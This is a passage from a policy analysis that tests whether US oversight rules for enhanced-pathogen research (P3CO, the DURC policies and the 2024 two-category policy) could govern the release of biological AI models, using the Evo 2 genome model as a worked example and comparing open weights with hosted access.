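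The other disputed case is a Boston University study, posted in October 2022, in which researchers combined two strains of SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19. GAO explains that the Federal Select Agent Program did not cover the study because the only SARS-CoV-2 hybrids it regulated were those made with the original SARS virus. CDC had kept SARS-CoV-2 off the list because listing it would have burdened the laboratories that were testing patients and developing treatments. The DURC policies did not cover the study either, because every agent on their list was also a select agent. Of the three federal programmes GAO compared, only P3CO could have applied, and its review panel had seen only influenza projects by September 2022.

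It is unclear from the text whether P3CO should have applied. HHS defined an enhanced pathogen by an increase in transmissibility or virulence but did not specify which strain to compare it with. A hybrid of two strains can be more dangerous than one parent and less dangerous than the other, so whether it counts as enhanced can depend on which parent is used for comparison, as it did in the Gryphon study.

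The government asked NSABB in February 2022 to evaluate the P3CO and DURC policies. NSABB (2023) considered the definition too narrow, warning that its focus on pathogens both "highly" transmissible and "highly" virulent could lead officials to overlook some risky research. Washington Examiner's *Advisers call for greater NIH oversight of pathogens including coronavirus* reports that the board wanted the definition to include pathogens that are at least moderately transmissible.

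The board's and GAO's criticisms need different fixes. If the definition is too narrow, as the board argued, an official who applies it correctly will still let dangerous projects through, and the remedy is to lower the threshold. If "reasonably anticipated" is too vague, as GAO argued, a lower threshold won't help much, because officials will still disagree about which projects are likely to cross it. They need a stated probability, or worked examples of projects on either side of the threshold. HHS had pointed them to examples in NSABB's 2016 report, but GAO found that these mostly repeated the definition.

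The panel applies the eight criteria only after a referral, so changing them would have made no difference to the EcoHealth grant or the Boston University study.

### Reviews behind closed doors

OSTP's *Recommended Policy Guidance for Departmental Development of Review Mechanisms* (2017) urged agencies to be transparent with the public about funded projects "to the maximum extent possible" and planned an evaluation within a year of adoption. Yet in January 2019 news broke that HHS had approved new experiments with enhanced pathogens without notifying the public or explaining how it reached the decision.

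In *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation*, the public-health researchers Inglesby and Lipsitch (2020) used these approvals to argue that HHS should name the reviewers and publish its assessment of risks and benefits, including any dissent, before releasing any money. They accepted that ordinary grant reviews stay private. A mistake in an ordinary review mainly risks spending government money on the wrong project, but a mistake about one of these projects could harm people who have nothing to do with the research. They also wanted the NIH director or the health secretary to sign each approval, because outsiders could not tell how senior the approving official was.

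GAO reached a similar view in 2023. HHS would not disclose who sat on the panel, so GAO could not judge whether the members had the right expertise, and HHS did not explain publicly how they applied the criteria. HHS withheld this information because staff had received threats over their supposed involvement in gain-of-function research, applicants' ideas needed protection, and officials thought reviewers would speak more frankly in private. These are good reasons to withhold names and unpublished experimental plans, but weaker reasons to withhold the argument for a decision. GAO asked only for non-sensitive information. HHS neither agreed nor disagreed with the recommendations on transparency and on defining "reasonably anticipated", and it had implemented neither by December 2025.

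Secrecy was especially damaging to the third criterion, which had no scale or threshold. People learn what such a standard means from the cases decided under it. Published reasons for even three or four decisions would have shown later panels, applicants and critics how much benefit had justified how much risk. Without them, new panel members had only the criterion's vague wording to work from.

Inglesby and Lipsitch also found that HHS never defined what responsible communication means in the sixth criterion, although NIH expects researchers to publish their results. Once they do, scientists anywhere can try to repeat the work, and HHS cannot know how safely they will do it. The panel's check on one laboratory's safety record under the fifth criterion offers no protection when other laboratories repeat the work. This problem is even more serious for a model whose weights anyone can download.

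### Why there were so few cases

Supporters of the framework can point out that NSABB had led people to expect few reviews. The board had described only a small subset of gain-of-function research as needing extra oversight, and HHS wrote its definition to match. Other agencies had little to refer. CDC had received no funding requests for such research by September 2022, the Food and Drug Administration had funded none, and GAO reports that ASPR has a policy against funding gain-of-function work. NIH told GAO that it supported roughly 200 to 300 projects a year involving the agents and toxins on the DURC list, but that total doesn't show that NIAID missed anything, because most research on a dangerous pathogen does not try to make it more dangerous.

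Researchers may also have avoided such work. A scientist who expects a slow, secret review with an uncertain result has good reason to propose something else, and NIAID's committee gave applicants the option of removing the work that needed review. If applicants switched to safer methods that answered the same questions, they met the aim of the fourth criterion before the panel saw their proposals, and the framework may have been succeeding. But if they gave up useful research because the process was unpredictable, the public lost the benefits of that research, and the number of reviews doesn't measure that loss.

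The third explanation is that agencies failed to refer projects they should have, as critics believe happened with the EcoHealth grant. Any of the three would account for the small number of reviews, and more than one may be true. Telling them apart would require HHS to publish how many proposals NIAID's committee considered, how many it judged to fall outside the definition and why, and how many applicants removed work to avoid review. Officials at ASPR and CDC told GAO they would support releasing similar figures, such as the number of pathogen projects agencies had reviewed and the number they had turned down because of risk.

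## The P3CO criteria applied to the release of Evo 2

The P3CO panel reviewed only four projects, so its record gives little indication of how well its eight criteria would work for a biological model. This section applies the criteria to Evo 2, a genome model that the Arc Institute released in February 2025, because its developers took precautions against misuse, tested them and published the results. HHS never reviewed Evo 2 and was not required to. P3CO was still in force at the time, but it covered work with enhanced pathogens, which training a model does not involve. The review below is hypothetical and relies on public evidence.

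### What Arc released

Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in Palo Alto, built Evo 2 with the chip company NVIDIA and scientists from several universities. The model predicts the next base, or letter, in a DNA sequence, much as a chatbot predicts the next word. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues describe two main versions in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, one with 7 billion weights and one with 40 billion. They trained the larger version on 9.3 trillion bases from bacteria, plants, animals and other forms of life, and it can process a million bases at once. According to Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025), training took several months on more than 2,000 NVIDIA processors. RoseTTAFold needed only four weeks on eight processors.

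A model that predicts DNA well is mainly useful for scoring mutations and writing new DNA. Scoring works because a mutation that makes a sequence much less probable has often damaged something that evolution preserved. In tests on BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer, Arc reports that Evo 2 was over 90% accurate at separating harmless mutations from potentially harmful ones. To write DNA, the model continues a sequence from an opening stretch. Brixi and colleagues used Evo 2 to generate DNA resembling a small bacterial genome and a yeast chromosome.

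The developers left out of the training data the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. They kept the genomes of bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. They wanted to avoid spreading an ability to design or alter viruses that cause human disease.

They then ran three tests on the finished model. It predicted the genomes of the excluded viruses poorly. Its scores for mutations in proteins from viruses that infect humans did not correlate with laboratory measurements of the mutations' effects, although its scores for bacterial and human proteins were competitive with those of leading protein models. When they tried to make it produce proteins from human viruses, the output matched the real sequences about as well as would be expected by chance.

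Arc published the weights of both versions, the code for training and running them, and the training data, which makes this a fully open release in the table above. Arc offers the smaller version on its *evo2_7b* page on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and pass on the files. Its weights take up 13.8 gigabytes, so they would fit on an ordinary memory stick.

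*Nature* published the peer-reviewed version of the paper, *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, in March 2026. By then, people had downloaded the models from Hugging Face more than 100,000 times, according to *Evo 2*, a progress report Arc Institute published the same day. The software's package page, also titled *Evo 2*, now lists further versions, including one with 20 billion weights and one fine-tuned on a family of phages, but no successor.

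If a panel had met in early February 2025, when the Evo 2 files were ready to upload, it could have answered yes or no on each criterion, or found the evidence inconclusive. HHS planned for yes and no answers but gave no instructions for what to do when the evidence was inconclusive.

### Scientific merit and pandemic potential

On scientific merit, the panel would ask whether independent experts had confirmed that the model does what its developers claim. In February 2025 the main evidence was the developers' preprint, which had not yet been peer reviewed, so the panel would have had to find reviewers itself, as NIH does for grant proposals. *Nature* accepted the paper a year later, so the answer is now yes. Outside researchers have since found limits to the model. *Probing 3D Chromatin Structure Awareness in Evo2 DNA Language Model* (2026) tested whether Evo 2 had learned the signals that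 govern how DNA folds inside a cell, and found that it did not distinguish them from random controls. This result narrows the model's uses without making the work unsound.

The pandemic potential criterion is stranger when applied to models. P3CO required the panel to find that the pathogen was a credible source of a future pandemic, presumably because nobody should run such risks to study a pathogen that would never threaten people. Taken literally, the criterion would count a model's safety against it. A model that could never help anyone make a pandemic pathogen would fail, and the panel would have to recommend against releasing it.

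A release panel would need to adapt the criterion and apply it first, asking whether the model could give someone real help in making a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic. If the answer is plainly no, the developer can publish without further review. The three tests suggest the answer is no for Evo 2 exactly as Arc published it. But Brixi and colleagues warned that further training for a specific task might get round the exclusion, and their three tests did not cover that possibility. The panel therefore could not have answered the question for users who can retrain the model.

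The panel would also have wanted to know what the developers had excluded. Arc Institute's announcement refers to "pathogens that infect humans and other complex organisms", which would include bacteria. The preprint, however, describes excluding viruses, and its three tests concern viruses. The difference may not matter much to a panel worried about pandemics, since viruses are the main concern, but the DURC list of 15 agents and toxins included several bacteria.

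### Weighing benefits and risks

P3CO panels weighed the benefits and risks of a research plan that specified the experiments, the laboratory and the scientific question. They could estimate the value of answering that question and ask for changes to experiments that looked too dangerous. A published model comes with no such plan, so a panel would have to ask whether publishing the weights offers enough benefit over hosted access to justify the risk it adds beyond that posed by existing tools.

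Evo 2's benefits are real but scattered. Arc Institute says one group used the model's scores to study how variants near a gene linked to Alzheimer's disease contribute to risk, and another used the model to sort harmful from harmless mutations in farm animals. A third group compressed Evo 2 into a much smaller model for studying how genomes fold, cutting the time and memory needed by a factor of 500. Arc's own scientists tried to design DNA that is accessible in one type of human cell and closed in another, a step towards gene therapies that act only in the intended cells. Four of their 24 designs produced more than a twofold difference between the two cell types.

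How much Evo 2 adds to existing models also depends on the task. When Brixi and colleagues tested it on known disease mutations, three existing models did better on single-letter changes in the parts of genes that code for proteins. Evo 2 did better on insertions and deletions, and on mutations in the DNA outside those parts, which is most of the genome. A panel could reasonably count this as a benefit that no other tool supplied, though more to research than to patients. *Genomic language models could transform medicine but not yet* treats Evo 2 as a milestone for the field but also sets out the practical obstacles to medical use.

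Evo 2's biggest benefits may be ones that nobody can list. Arc's chief technology officer, Dave Burke, compared the model to the core of an operating system, on which other people build applications, and expected uses that the team had not imagined. He may well be right, and much basic research also leads to uses that nobody imagined. But a panel cannot put a value on such uses, and if it accepts them as an argument for Evo 2, it will have to accept them for every general-purpose model.

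Benefits add up across users, so doubling the number of competent researchers will probably produce about twice as much useful work. Risk depends mainly on the most capable person who wants to do harm, and honest users do nothing to offset that harm. If 10,000 people benefit equally from a model and the developer cannot verify 500 of them, turning those 500 away loses 5% of the benefit. This removes nearly all the risk if the one dangerous user is among them, but none if that user is a scientist with good credentials. A P3CO panel never faced this problem, because it knew who would do the work.

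Releasing the model could most increase the danger from people who are more capable than an amateur but less capable than a state weapons programme. A state programme has its own experts and might gain little from a public model, while an amateur might gain a design but have no means of making it. A panel would therefore need evidence about what the model adds for people between the two.

The phage experiment is the closest evidence available on turning a design into an organism. Engadget's *AI is now making new viruses* reports that researchers at Arc and Stanford further trained Evo 1 and Evo 2 on about 15,000 relatives of a small virus that infects only *E. coli* bacteria. The models generated around 700,000 candidates, and the team made and tested 285, of which 16 worked. Supporters of open release can cite this as a step towards treating antibiotic-resistant infections, and critics can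 cite it as proof that a design from a genome model can become a working virus. The result supports only a modest version of each claim, because specialists did the work on a virus with just 11 genes and about 94% of their chosen designs failed. Homeland Security News Wire's *AI‑Designed Viruses Are a Test of Whether Biosecurity Can Keep Pace*, a commentary by engineers in vaccine manufacturing and public health security, adds that each step between a digital design and a working virus offers a chance to reduce the risk.

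To answer the benefit-risk question properly, a panel would want evidence on at least five points:

1. How well the unmodified model handles the sequences of concern. The developers' three tests covered this for viruses before release.
2. How well it handles them after further training. The preprint offered a warning and no measurement. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) took up the question with the 7-billion-weight version in October 2025, eight months after release.
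3. How it compares with tools that anyone can already get. Arc made many such comparisons for beneficial tasks. For viral tasks, *ViroBench* (2026) set Evo 2 beside other genome models in May 2026.
4. Whether better performance on such tests makes a real attack more likely to succeed. The public evidence on Evo 2 does not reach this far, and the most direct experiments would be too dangerous to run.
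5. What people have achieved with the weights that they could not have achieved through hosted access. Arc gives examples but no count.

In February 2025 the panel would have had good evidence on the first point and on part of the third. Brixi and colleagues called their work one of the most comprehensive evaluations of its kind, but also wrote that few such risk assessments existed and that the field needed more. Both statements can be true because the standard for these assessments was low.

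The panel could not have reached a finding, because the evidence in front of it could not show whether the exclusion would hold. A member who trusted the exclusion would see large benefits and little danger, while a member who expected users to undo it would see a general-purpose design tool that nobody could recall. A sensible panel would have asked Arc to measure the effect of further training before uploading anything, since outside researchers were able to study it within months.

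### Looking for a less risky alternative

P3CO's test of alternatives is easier to apply, because hosted access, the obvious alternative to open weights, already exists. The panel would ask whether hosted access would let researchers do the same work equally well with less risk, and it could compare what each option allows. Visitors to Arc's Evo Designer website can generate and score sequences. NVIDIA offers a hosted service for generating sequences, but directs developers who want to fine-tune the model on their own data to download it.

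A hosted service is enough for a geneticist who wants scores for a few hundred mutations, and it may be better, since the 40-billion-parameter version needs several expensive processors to run. Other work needs more than answers to queries. The team's best BRCA1 results came from training a second program on the model's internal representations, and researchers had to look inside Evo 2 to see which biological features it had learned. The phage designs depended on fine-tuning. A host could offer some of these functions on its own servers, with checks on what users upload, but Arc or NVIDIA would have to build and pay for that service.

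HHS's wording makes the riskier option easier to justify. The panel had to look for alternatives that were "feasible" and "equally efficacious", so a safer method that worked slightly less well didn't count. This is a fair standard for one experiment, but a general-purpose model has thousands of uses, and hosted access will always be a little worse for at least one of them. A release panel would do better to ask how much useful work would be lost under hosted access, and whether vetted researchers could download the weights to do that work.

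Under that wording, Evo 2's open release looks hard to justify for simple queries, because hosted services already handled them. It is unclear whether the release was justified for fine-tuning and research on the model's internals, because that depends on how well a vetted-download scheme would work and how many researchers it would exclude.

A P3CO panel could deal with a mixed answer by dividing the project, as it did with the influenza project referred in 2019, because a laboratory can drop one experiment and continue the others. (Unlike the earlier account, HHS's more recent summary says that the panel found the enhanced-pathogen work in that project unacceptable as proposed.) Arc couldn't publish weights that worked only for breast-cancer genetics, so a release panel would have to distinguish between users instead.

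### Unknown users and responsible communication

Arc itself would probably pass P3CO's test of capacity to work safely. Its team consulted experts who had raised concerns about the first Evo model, and Stanford professor of medicine Tina Hernandez-Boussard and members of her laboratory helped with responsible development. But with an open model, the users' conduct matters more than the developer's, so the panel would have to ask whether everyone who downloads the weights has shown the ability and the will to use them safely.

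The release of Evo 2 does not meet this criterion, and no open-weight release would, because nobody knows who the users are. Arc's figure of 100,000 downloads doesn't show how many people have the model, because one person may download it many times and then share copies that no website counts. The release also fails the requirement to respond quickly to accidents and breaches, because Arc could not recall existing copies if it discovered a dangerous ability in Evo 2.

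Evo 2 easily meets the criterion on responsible communication as HHS worded it. The developers published their methods, explained the exclusion, reported the tests and warned about further training. But the criterion is based on the assumption that dangerous work stays in the laboratory and only a description of it is published, whereas a developer who releases weights publishes the product itself.

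The criterion becomes useful if the panel applies it to each item the developer wants to publish. Arc released findings, weights, running code, training code and a data set, and could have released any of these without the others. Publishing only the findings would have shown other scientists what genome models can do. The training code and data let people check the work or build a similar model from scratch, though building one at the larger size takes enormous computing power. The weights let people use the model at once. Brixi and colleagues argue in general terms that openness lets others examine, reproduce and build on the work, but they don't make a separate case for each item, so the panel would have no answer to the reworded criterion.

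### Oversight after download, and ethics

Instead of P3CO's criterion on funding and oversight, a release panel would ask whether anyone could supervise the model for as long as people used it. Nobody could do this for Evo 2, because a host can supervise at least some use of a model but not the use of downloaded copies. Federal funding would not have changed that, because grant terms do not bind people who later download the model.

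A federally funded laboratory that used Evo 2 to plan work on an enhanced pathogen would still have needed P3CO review for the experiments themselves. That requirement provides some oversight after the model's release, but only of users who were already supervised.

The ethical criterion needs no new wording, because the panel would consider the same values as before. Brixi and colleagues checked whether Evo 2's predictions were less accurate for people of some ancestries, a known fault in genetic tools, and found similar accuracy across populations. Open weights also help scientists whose institutions could not train such a model, although they still need suitable processors to run it. But people everywhere would share the risk of a pandemic, and most of them had no say in the release and may never benefit from it.

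A panel can't decide from those considerations alone. It also needs to judge how likely the harm is, and the evidence on risk is missing, as it was for pathogen research. A panel can discuss the ethics of a model as well as it could those of an experiment, but in both cases there is little guarantee that another panel would agree.

### Which criteria carry over

| Criterion | Answer for Evo 2's open release | Use in release decisions |
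|---|---|---|
| Scientific merit | Yes, after peer review a year later | Works unchanged |
| Ethical justification | No agreed answer | Works unchanged, as loosely as before |
| Credible source of a pandemic | Tests point to no for the published model; no answer after further training | Works once reversed and used as a first filter |
| Benefits justify risks | No answer | Works once reworded to compare forms of access, if someone supplies the evidence |
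| No less risky alternative | No for simple queries; unclear for other uses | Works once reworded to compare hosted access with open weights |
| Responsible communication | Yes as worded; no answer item by item | Works once applied to each published item |
| Capacity to work safely | No | Does not work for open weights |
| Funding that allows continuing oversight | No | Does not work for open weights |

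Under HHS's rule that a project must meet every criterion, the panel would have recommended against the open release of Evo 2. Any open-weight model would fail, even one that predicts drought resistance in wheat, because its users would be unknown and oversight would be lost. The rule therefore amounts to a ban on open weights, and anyone who wants such a ban should argue for it directly.

In a pathogen review, the two failed criteria gave the panel some protection against its own mistakes, because a careful laboratory under continuing supervision could contain a risk that the panel had underestimated. If they are dropped, an open release depends almost entirely on the panel judging the balance of benefit and risk correctly the first time, and the evidence on Evo 2 was thinnest on that balance.

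Both criteria become usable again if the developer keeps the weights, because a host can still supervise its users. The P3CO criteria therefore suit decisions about hosted or managed access much better than decisions about publishing weights. If the weights were published, the panel would need a substitute for that supervision.

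## The two risk categories of the 2024 policy as release tiers

Under P3CO, every project an agency referred went to the same kind of panel and faced the same criteria. In May 2024 OSTP issued a replacement that merged P3CO with the DURC policies and divided risky research into two categories, with closer review for the more dangerous one. Tiers appeal to anyone writing model release rules because a developer can choose between several forms of access and would like to match each to a level of risk.

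### How the two categories work

The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) sets a three-part test for each category. Reviewers assess the agent, then the expected outcome of the work, then the risk. A project must meet all three parts to fall into a category, and one that meets the tests for both counts as Category 2.

| | Category 1 | Category 2 |
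|---|---|---|
| Agent | A pathogen or toxin on a list | Any pathogen with pandemic potential, or one that the work may give such potential |
| Expected outcome | One of nine | One of four |
| Judgement of risk | The work is DURC: someone could misuse its results, with little or no change, to pose a significant threat | The work will develop, use or transfer a PEPP, or an eradicated or extinct pandemic pathogen, that may pose a significant threat |
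| Who decides | The funding agency | A senior official, after a department panel makes a recommendation |
| Progress reports | Every year | Every six months |

The Category 1 list is much longer than the earlier DURC policies' list of 15 agents and toxins. It includes everything in the Federal Select Agent Program, all pathogens in NIH's Risk Group 4, which usually have no treatment or vaccine, and most of those in Risk Group 3, which may have one. The government left out a few serious Risk Group 3 pathogens, such as HIV and the bacterium that causes tuberculosis, because existing drugs and other safeguards make them less likely to pose a major threat.

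A Category 1 project must be likely to do at least one of nine things:

- make a pathogen spread more easily within or between species
- make it cause worse disease, or make a harmless microbe cause disease
- make a toxin more potent, or produce a new one
- make a pathogen or toxin more stable in the environment or easier to disseminate
- change which hosts or tissues it affects
- make it harder to detect with standard tests
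- make it more resistant to drugs, vaccines or other countermeasures
- help it overcome immunity that people or animals already have
- make a host population more susceptible

Most of these come from the seven effects in the 2012 policy, some of which were split in two. The government moved the recreation of extinct agents to Category 2, where the outcome also covers using or transferring an extinct pandemic pathogen or an existing PEPP, even if it is unmodified. The other three Category 2 outcomes are greater transmissibility, virulence and ability to evade immunity, all in humans.

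A pathogen has pandemic potential if it is likely able to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and would probably cause moderate to severe disease or death. This threshold is lower than P3CO's and largely addresses NSABB's complaint that the old definition was too narrow. A PEPP is a pathogen of this kind that results from an experiment, so the definition excludes natural viruses, as P3CO's did.

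The U.S. Government's *Implementation Guidance for the United States Government Policy for Oversight* (2024) adds the worked examples that P3CO lacked. In these examples, the natural Ebola virus does not have pandemic potential because none of its outbreaks has become a pandemic. The original strain of SARS-CoV-2 had pandemic potential in early 2020 but no longer did by May 2024, when people had vaccines, treatments and some immunity. The guidance also helps with a problem raised by the Boston University study, which is how to choose the parent strain to compare a hybrid with. A hybrid of two pathogens with pandemic potential may need Category 2 review if it could be more transmissible or virulent than at least one of them.

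### What "reasonably anticipated" means, and who decides

The 2024 policy defines "reasonably anticipated", a phrase GAO had criticised HHS for leaving unexplained. An outcome is reasonably anticipated if experts in the field would generally expect it "with a non-trivial likelihood". It does not have to be certain or more likely than not, but the definition excludes outcomes that are technically possible yet highly unlikely.

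In one example from the guidance, an influenza experiment needs Category 2 review because experts think it could make the virus spread more easily, even though it will most likely weaken the virus. The researcher does not have to poll other experts, but must consider the range of views they would probably hold. The government still gave no numerical threshold, so reviewers could disagree about whether a 2% chance of a dangerous result requires review, though no longer about a 40% chance.

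Researchers first check the agent and the outcome. The institutional review entity, a committee of at least five people, then judges the risk and reports to the funding agency within 30 days of its review. The agency can accept or reject the committee's classification.

For Category 1, the agency's own reviewers weigh the benefits against the risks, and a member of the government's Senior Executive Service or an official of similar authority decides. For Category 2, the department convenes a panel from offices that do not report to the head of the body that would fund the work. The panel applies the P3CO criteria, without the one on pandemic potential, and makes a recommendation. An official of at least assistant secretary rank normally makes the final decision, but may delegate it to a deputy assistant secretary. The panel's advice is still not binding, but the agency must notify the panel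 at least 72 hours before funding starts, and the department must record any substantial departure from the advice. In both categories, reviewers aim to finish within 90 days of receiving the risk-benefit assessment and the draft mitigation plan.

This division of authority could work well for models. People close to the project would handle the routine cases, and people with no stake in it would review the few that could do the most damage. A private developer would have to find those reviewers itself, since it has no funding agency or department above it.

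### Three models and the first two parts of the test

Suppose a university has used federal money to build three models. The first predicts the shape of a protein from its sequence, as AlphaFold2 does. The second is a general genome model trained, like Evo 2, without the genomes of viruses that infect humans. The third predicts how changes in a respiratory virus affect its spread among people, to help a public-health agency decide which variants to watch.

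Officially, no biological AI model belongs in either category, because the policy excludes purely computational research and the government offered only voluntary guidance on it. Applying the category test to these models anyway shows which parts of it someone could use in a release rule.

None of the three meets the agent requirement. The policy defines a biological agent as a microorganism, infectious material or a component of one that can cause disease or other harm, and the guidance limits Category 1 to work that "directly involves" a listed agent or toxin. A file of sequences and the weights trained on it can't infect anyone.

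A reviewer could stretch the rule by treating a model as involving every agent whose sequences were in its training data. The protein model would then probably meet the agent part, since a broad collection of proteins will include some from listed pathogens. The genome model would too, because leaving out viruses does not remove the bacteria that cause anthrax and plague. But the model of viral spread would meet it only if its virus was on the list, and some respiratory viruses, such as adenoviruses, are not. The stretched rule could therefore cover the two general models and miss the one most relevant to pandemics.

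The outcome part has a similar problem, because all the outcomes are effects on pathogens, toxins or their hosts. A prediction that a change would help a virus spread does not change any virus. The reviewer could count what users later do with the prediction, but "reasonably anticipated" would then be much harder to apply, because experts would have to forecast the behaviour of everyone who downloads a published model instead of the result of a planned laboratory experiment by a known team.

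The policy does not specify whether to judge the likelihood of a dangerous outcome for each user or for all users together. The question hardly arises for a single laboratory, but a release rule would have to specify which. Suppose each user has a one in 100,000 chance of producing a dangerous outcome with the model. Experts would call that highly unlikely for any one person, but if 100,000 people use the model independently, the chance that at least one of them produces a dangerous outcome is about 63%. Judging all users together makes much more sense, since one success is enough to cause the harm.

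### The judgement of misuse

The third part of the Category 1 test suits software much better. Reviewers apply the definition of DURC, which, as in 2012, covers "knowledge, information, products, or technologies" and easily includes a model. The guidance suggests that reviewers consider questions that don't require a physical agent: how directly someone could misuse the results, how much skill and equipment misuse would take, who will have access, how new the information is and how serious the consequences could be.

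A committee would probably decide that the protein model isn't DURC. Knowing a protein's shape is far from enough to make a pathogen more dangerous, and researchers can already get similar predictions from other tools.

The answer for the genome model depends on whether fine-tuning it on the missing viruses counts as the "minor" modification that the definition allows. Fine-tuning is minor compared with the original training, which usually takes far more computing, but it may not be minor relative to what a typical biology laboratory can do. Under the guidance, reviewers consider the skill and resources that misuse would require, which suggests using the second comparison. A release rule could set a limit, for example by counting as minor any change that a trained student could make in a month on rented processors. Without such a limit, a committee could classify almost any genome model either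 way.

The model of viral spread is the strongest candidate for DURC because it directly estimates one of the nine outcomes. Someone trying to make a virus more transmissible would need little further analysis to identify the changes that the model predicts would work. They would still need the skill and materials to make the virus, which the guidance treats as a reason for less concern. The same predictions would also help the health agency. Two committees might well disagree about this model, but they would be weighing the relevant factors. A finding of DURC would not necessarily prevent release, since the policy allows reviewers to approve Category 1 research and its publication.

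The question about novelty works poorly when developers release models in quick succession. The guidance treats widely available information as less worrying, so a committee will tend to approve a model that is only slightly better than the last public one. Ten such approvals could lead to a model that the committee would have stopped if it had arrived in one step. A rule for models would do better to compare each release with a fixed baseline, such as the tools available on a chosen date.

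### Why a model can't reach Category 2

If reviewers dropped the agent and outcome parts and relied on judgement alone, a model could qualify for Category 1 but not Category 2. For Category 2, reviewers must judge whether the research will lead to the development, use or transfer of an actual pathogen, and a developer who uploads a model transfers only a file. Even if the model of viral spread made perfect predictions for every known virus, it would remain in Category 1.

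The government described the categories as a tiered system in which higher-risk research gets more oversight, but they also separate two kinds of risk. Category 1 mainly covers the misuse of results, and Category 2 mainly covers a dangerous pathogen reaching people, whether by accident or on purpose. For laboratory work, the second kind of risk is a reasonable sign of greater danger, since a pathogen that already exists can escape or be stolen, while someone who has only a description must still make it. For models, the kind of risk is a poor guide to the level of danger, because misuse of a very capable model could in principle do as much damage as the release of a PEPP, even though the model itself cannot leak out of a laboratory and infect people.

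A federally funded laboratory would need Category 2 review before making a PEPP from a design. As with Evo 2, that protection covers only users whom the government already supervises. A defender of the policy could argue that a design is harmless until someone makes it, but other users could make it without this review.

The higher category could cover models if reviewers judged what a model enables. They might ask whether experts would reasonably anticipate that access to the model would let someone make a PEPP who otherwise could not. The protein model would almost certainly fall outside the category. The model of viral spread might fall inside it, depending on its accuracy and on how much of an attacker's difficulty lies in choosing changes to the virus rather than making it. Evidence on both points would be hard to get, but reviewers would look for it before release, and the people with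 the most authority would review the most capable models.

### From levels of review to forms of access

Even with that change, the categories would determine only who reviews a model, how often the developer reports and who has the final say. They do not specify which models can have open weights and which must be limited to hosted access, so anyone who borrowed them would have to add those rules. One simple version would allow open weights for models outside both categories and limit Category 1 models to hosted access or vetted downloads. Category 2 models would stay with the developer unless a senior official approved some form of access.

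The timing of a classification also matters more for models than for experiments. As immunity grew, SARS-CoV-2 lost its pandemic potential as the guidance defines it, and the guidance allows for such changes in both directions. If researchers find during a project that their work may belong in either category, they must stop and report it. A developer could do much the same with a hosted model by suspending the service, but could not withdraw weights it had already published.

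The emergency waiver has the same problem. If a biological emergency made research on a particular agent urgent, a department secretary could suspend review of all proposals on that agent for 180 days and renew the suspension. In a new outbreak, health officials might want a model of viral spread just as urgently. An emergency exception for models should cover only forms of access that the developer can withdraw when the waiver ends.

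### A policy that barely started

The government gave agencies and institutions a year to prepare for the policy, which would take effect on 6 May 2025. In January, NIH (2025) announced that from 6 May it would apply the policy to all the research it funded, including grants already under way. Universities doing covered work needed a review entity, a designated contact and training for researchers. They also had to keep records for at least three years after a project ended and assure NIH every year that they were following the policy.

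The longer list of agents brought more laboratories under these duties. In January, NIH had yet to issue its promised notices on the content and format of the documents and the timetable for submitting them. West and Bohn (2025), in *NIH's Implementation of the U.S. Government Policy on Dual Use Research*, explained the two categories to research administrators that spring. In April, HRI (2025), an organisation that administers research grants, added a question about the categories to its proposal form.

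On 5 May, the day before the policy was due to start, the president signed Executive Order 14292. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) explains that the order gave OSTP 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy and told it to write guidance for suspending federally funded dangerous gain-of-function research in the meantime. The service noted that institutions had already drawn up plans and procedures for the 2024 policy and might no longer need them.

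Accounts of what happened next conflict. The University of Nebraska–Lincoln said the order halted implementation of the 2024 policy. The University of Maine (2025) told its researchers that the NIH notice issued after the order had itself been rescinded. In other accounts, the policy remained in force until it was replaced in July 2026.

NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) of 7 May rescinded the agency's January plan for carrying out the 2024 policy. It did not rescind the policy itself, which belonged to OSTP and which the notice described as "proposed". The University of Maine appears to have confused the two notices, because NIH marks the January one as rescinded and was still relying on the May one in July 2026. The U.S. Government formally replaced the 2024 policy only on 20 July 2026. It therefore remained official policy until then, but NIH never put it into regular use. This fits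 Kuiken's report in July 2025 that the older policies still governed the research. The position at other agencies is less clear, since none had issued a notice about the order by 9 May 2025.

In its *Implementation Update* (2025) of 18 June, NIH stopped funding dangerous gain-of-function research in countries of concern and in countries without adequate oversight. It suspended all other research that met the order's definition and refused to consider exceptions. Institutions had until 30 June to find any such projects that NIH had missed. OSTP's 120-day deadline for replacing the policy passed in early September 2025, and the replacement came ten months later. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept the paused projects on hold until NIH had set its own requirements for the new policy.

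NIH planned to start collecting documents under the two categories on 6 May 2025 but dropped the plan a day later, so its reviewers almost certainly never decided a case under either one. Anyone who borrows the categories for models can use the definitions and worked examples, but there are no decisions to show how reviewers would have applied them.

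## The 2024 policy's voluntary guidance on computational models

The 2024 policy left purely computational (in silico) research out of both its categories. In section 6.2.2, however, the U.S. Government encouraged institutions to oversee such research if it could lead to models "directly enabling the design of a PEPP or a novel biological agent or toxin". Part J.2 of the Implementation Guidance adds an example and some suggestions in about a page. The advice was voluntary and applied whatever the source of funding, so it extended to private projects that the earlier policies had not covered.

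### What the government asked for

The government suggested that an institution assess a project's benefits and risks, including how someone could misuse it, and then decide whether the work should go ahead. Where appropriate, the institution would also write a risk mitigation plan that covered how to share the results and data responsibly. Part J.2 adds models to section 6.2.2's list of what to share responsibly.

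For the assessment, officials referred developers to questions they had written for laboratory research. For sharing, the U.S. Government referred them to its list of options for publishing laboratory findings:

- publish everything
- publish everything with added context, such as the safety measures and the care taken over the decision to publish
- publish most of it, but remove the worrying details or put them behind access controls
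- share the work only with selected people
- share nothing

An institution could also delay publication until the risk had fallen in some clearly defined way. It was supposed to consider whether its choice would be hard to enforce and whether it needed a contingency plan. The publication options correspond roughly to open weights, managed access and no release, so they suit models fairly well. The enforcement question is especially useful for open weights, since nobody can supervise the people who download them.

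An institution in doubt could consult its funding agency. Officials acknowledged in part J.2 that best practices were still being developed, and they hoped these consultations would help them write guidance specific to in silico research.

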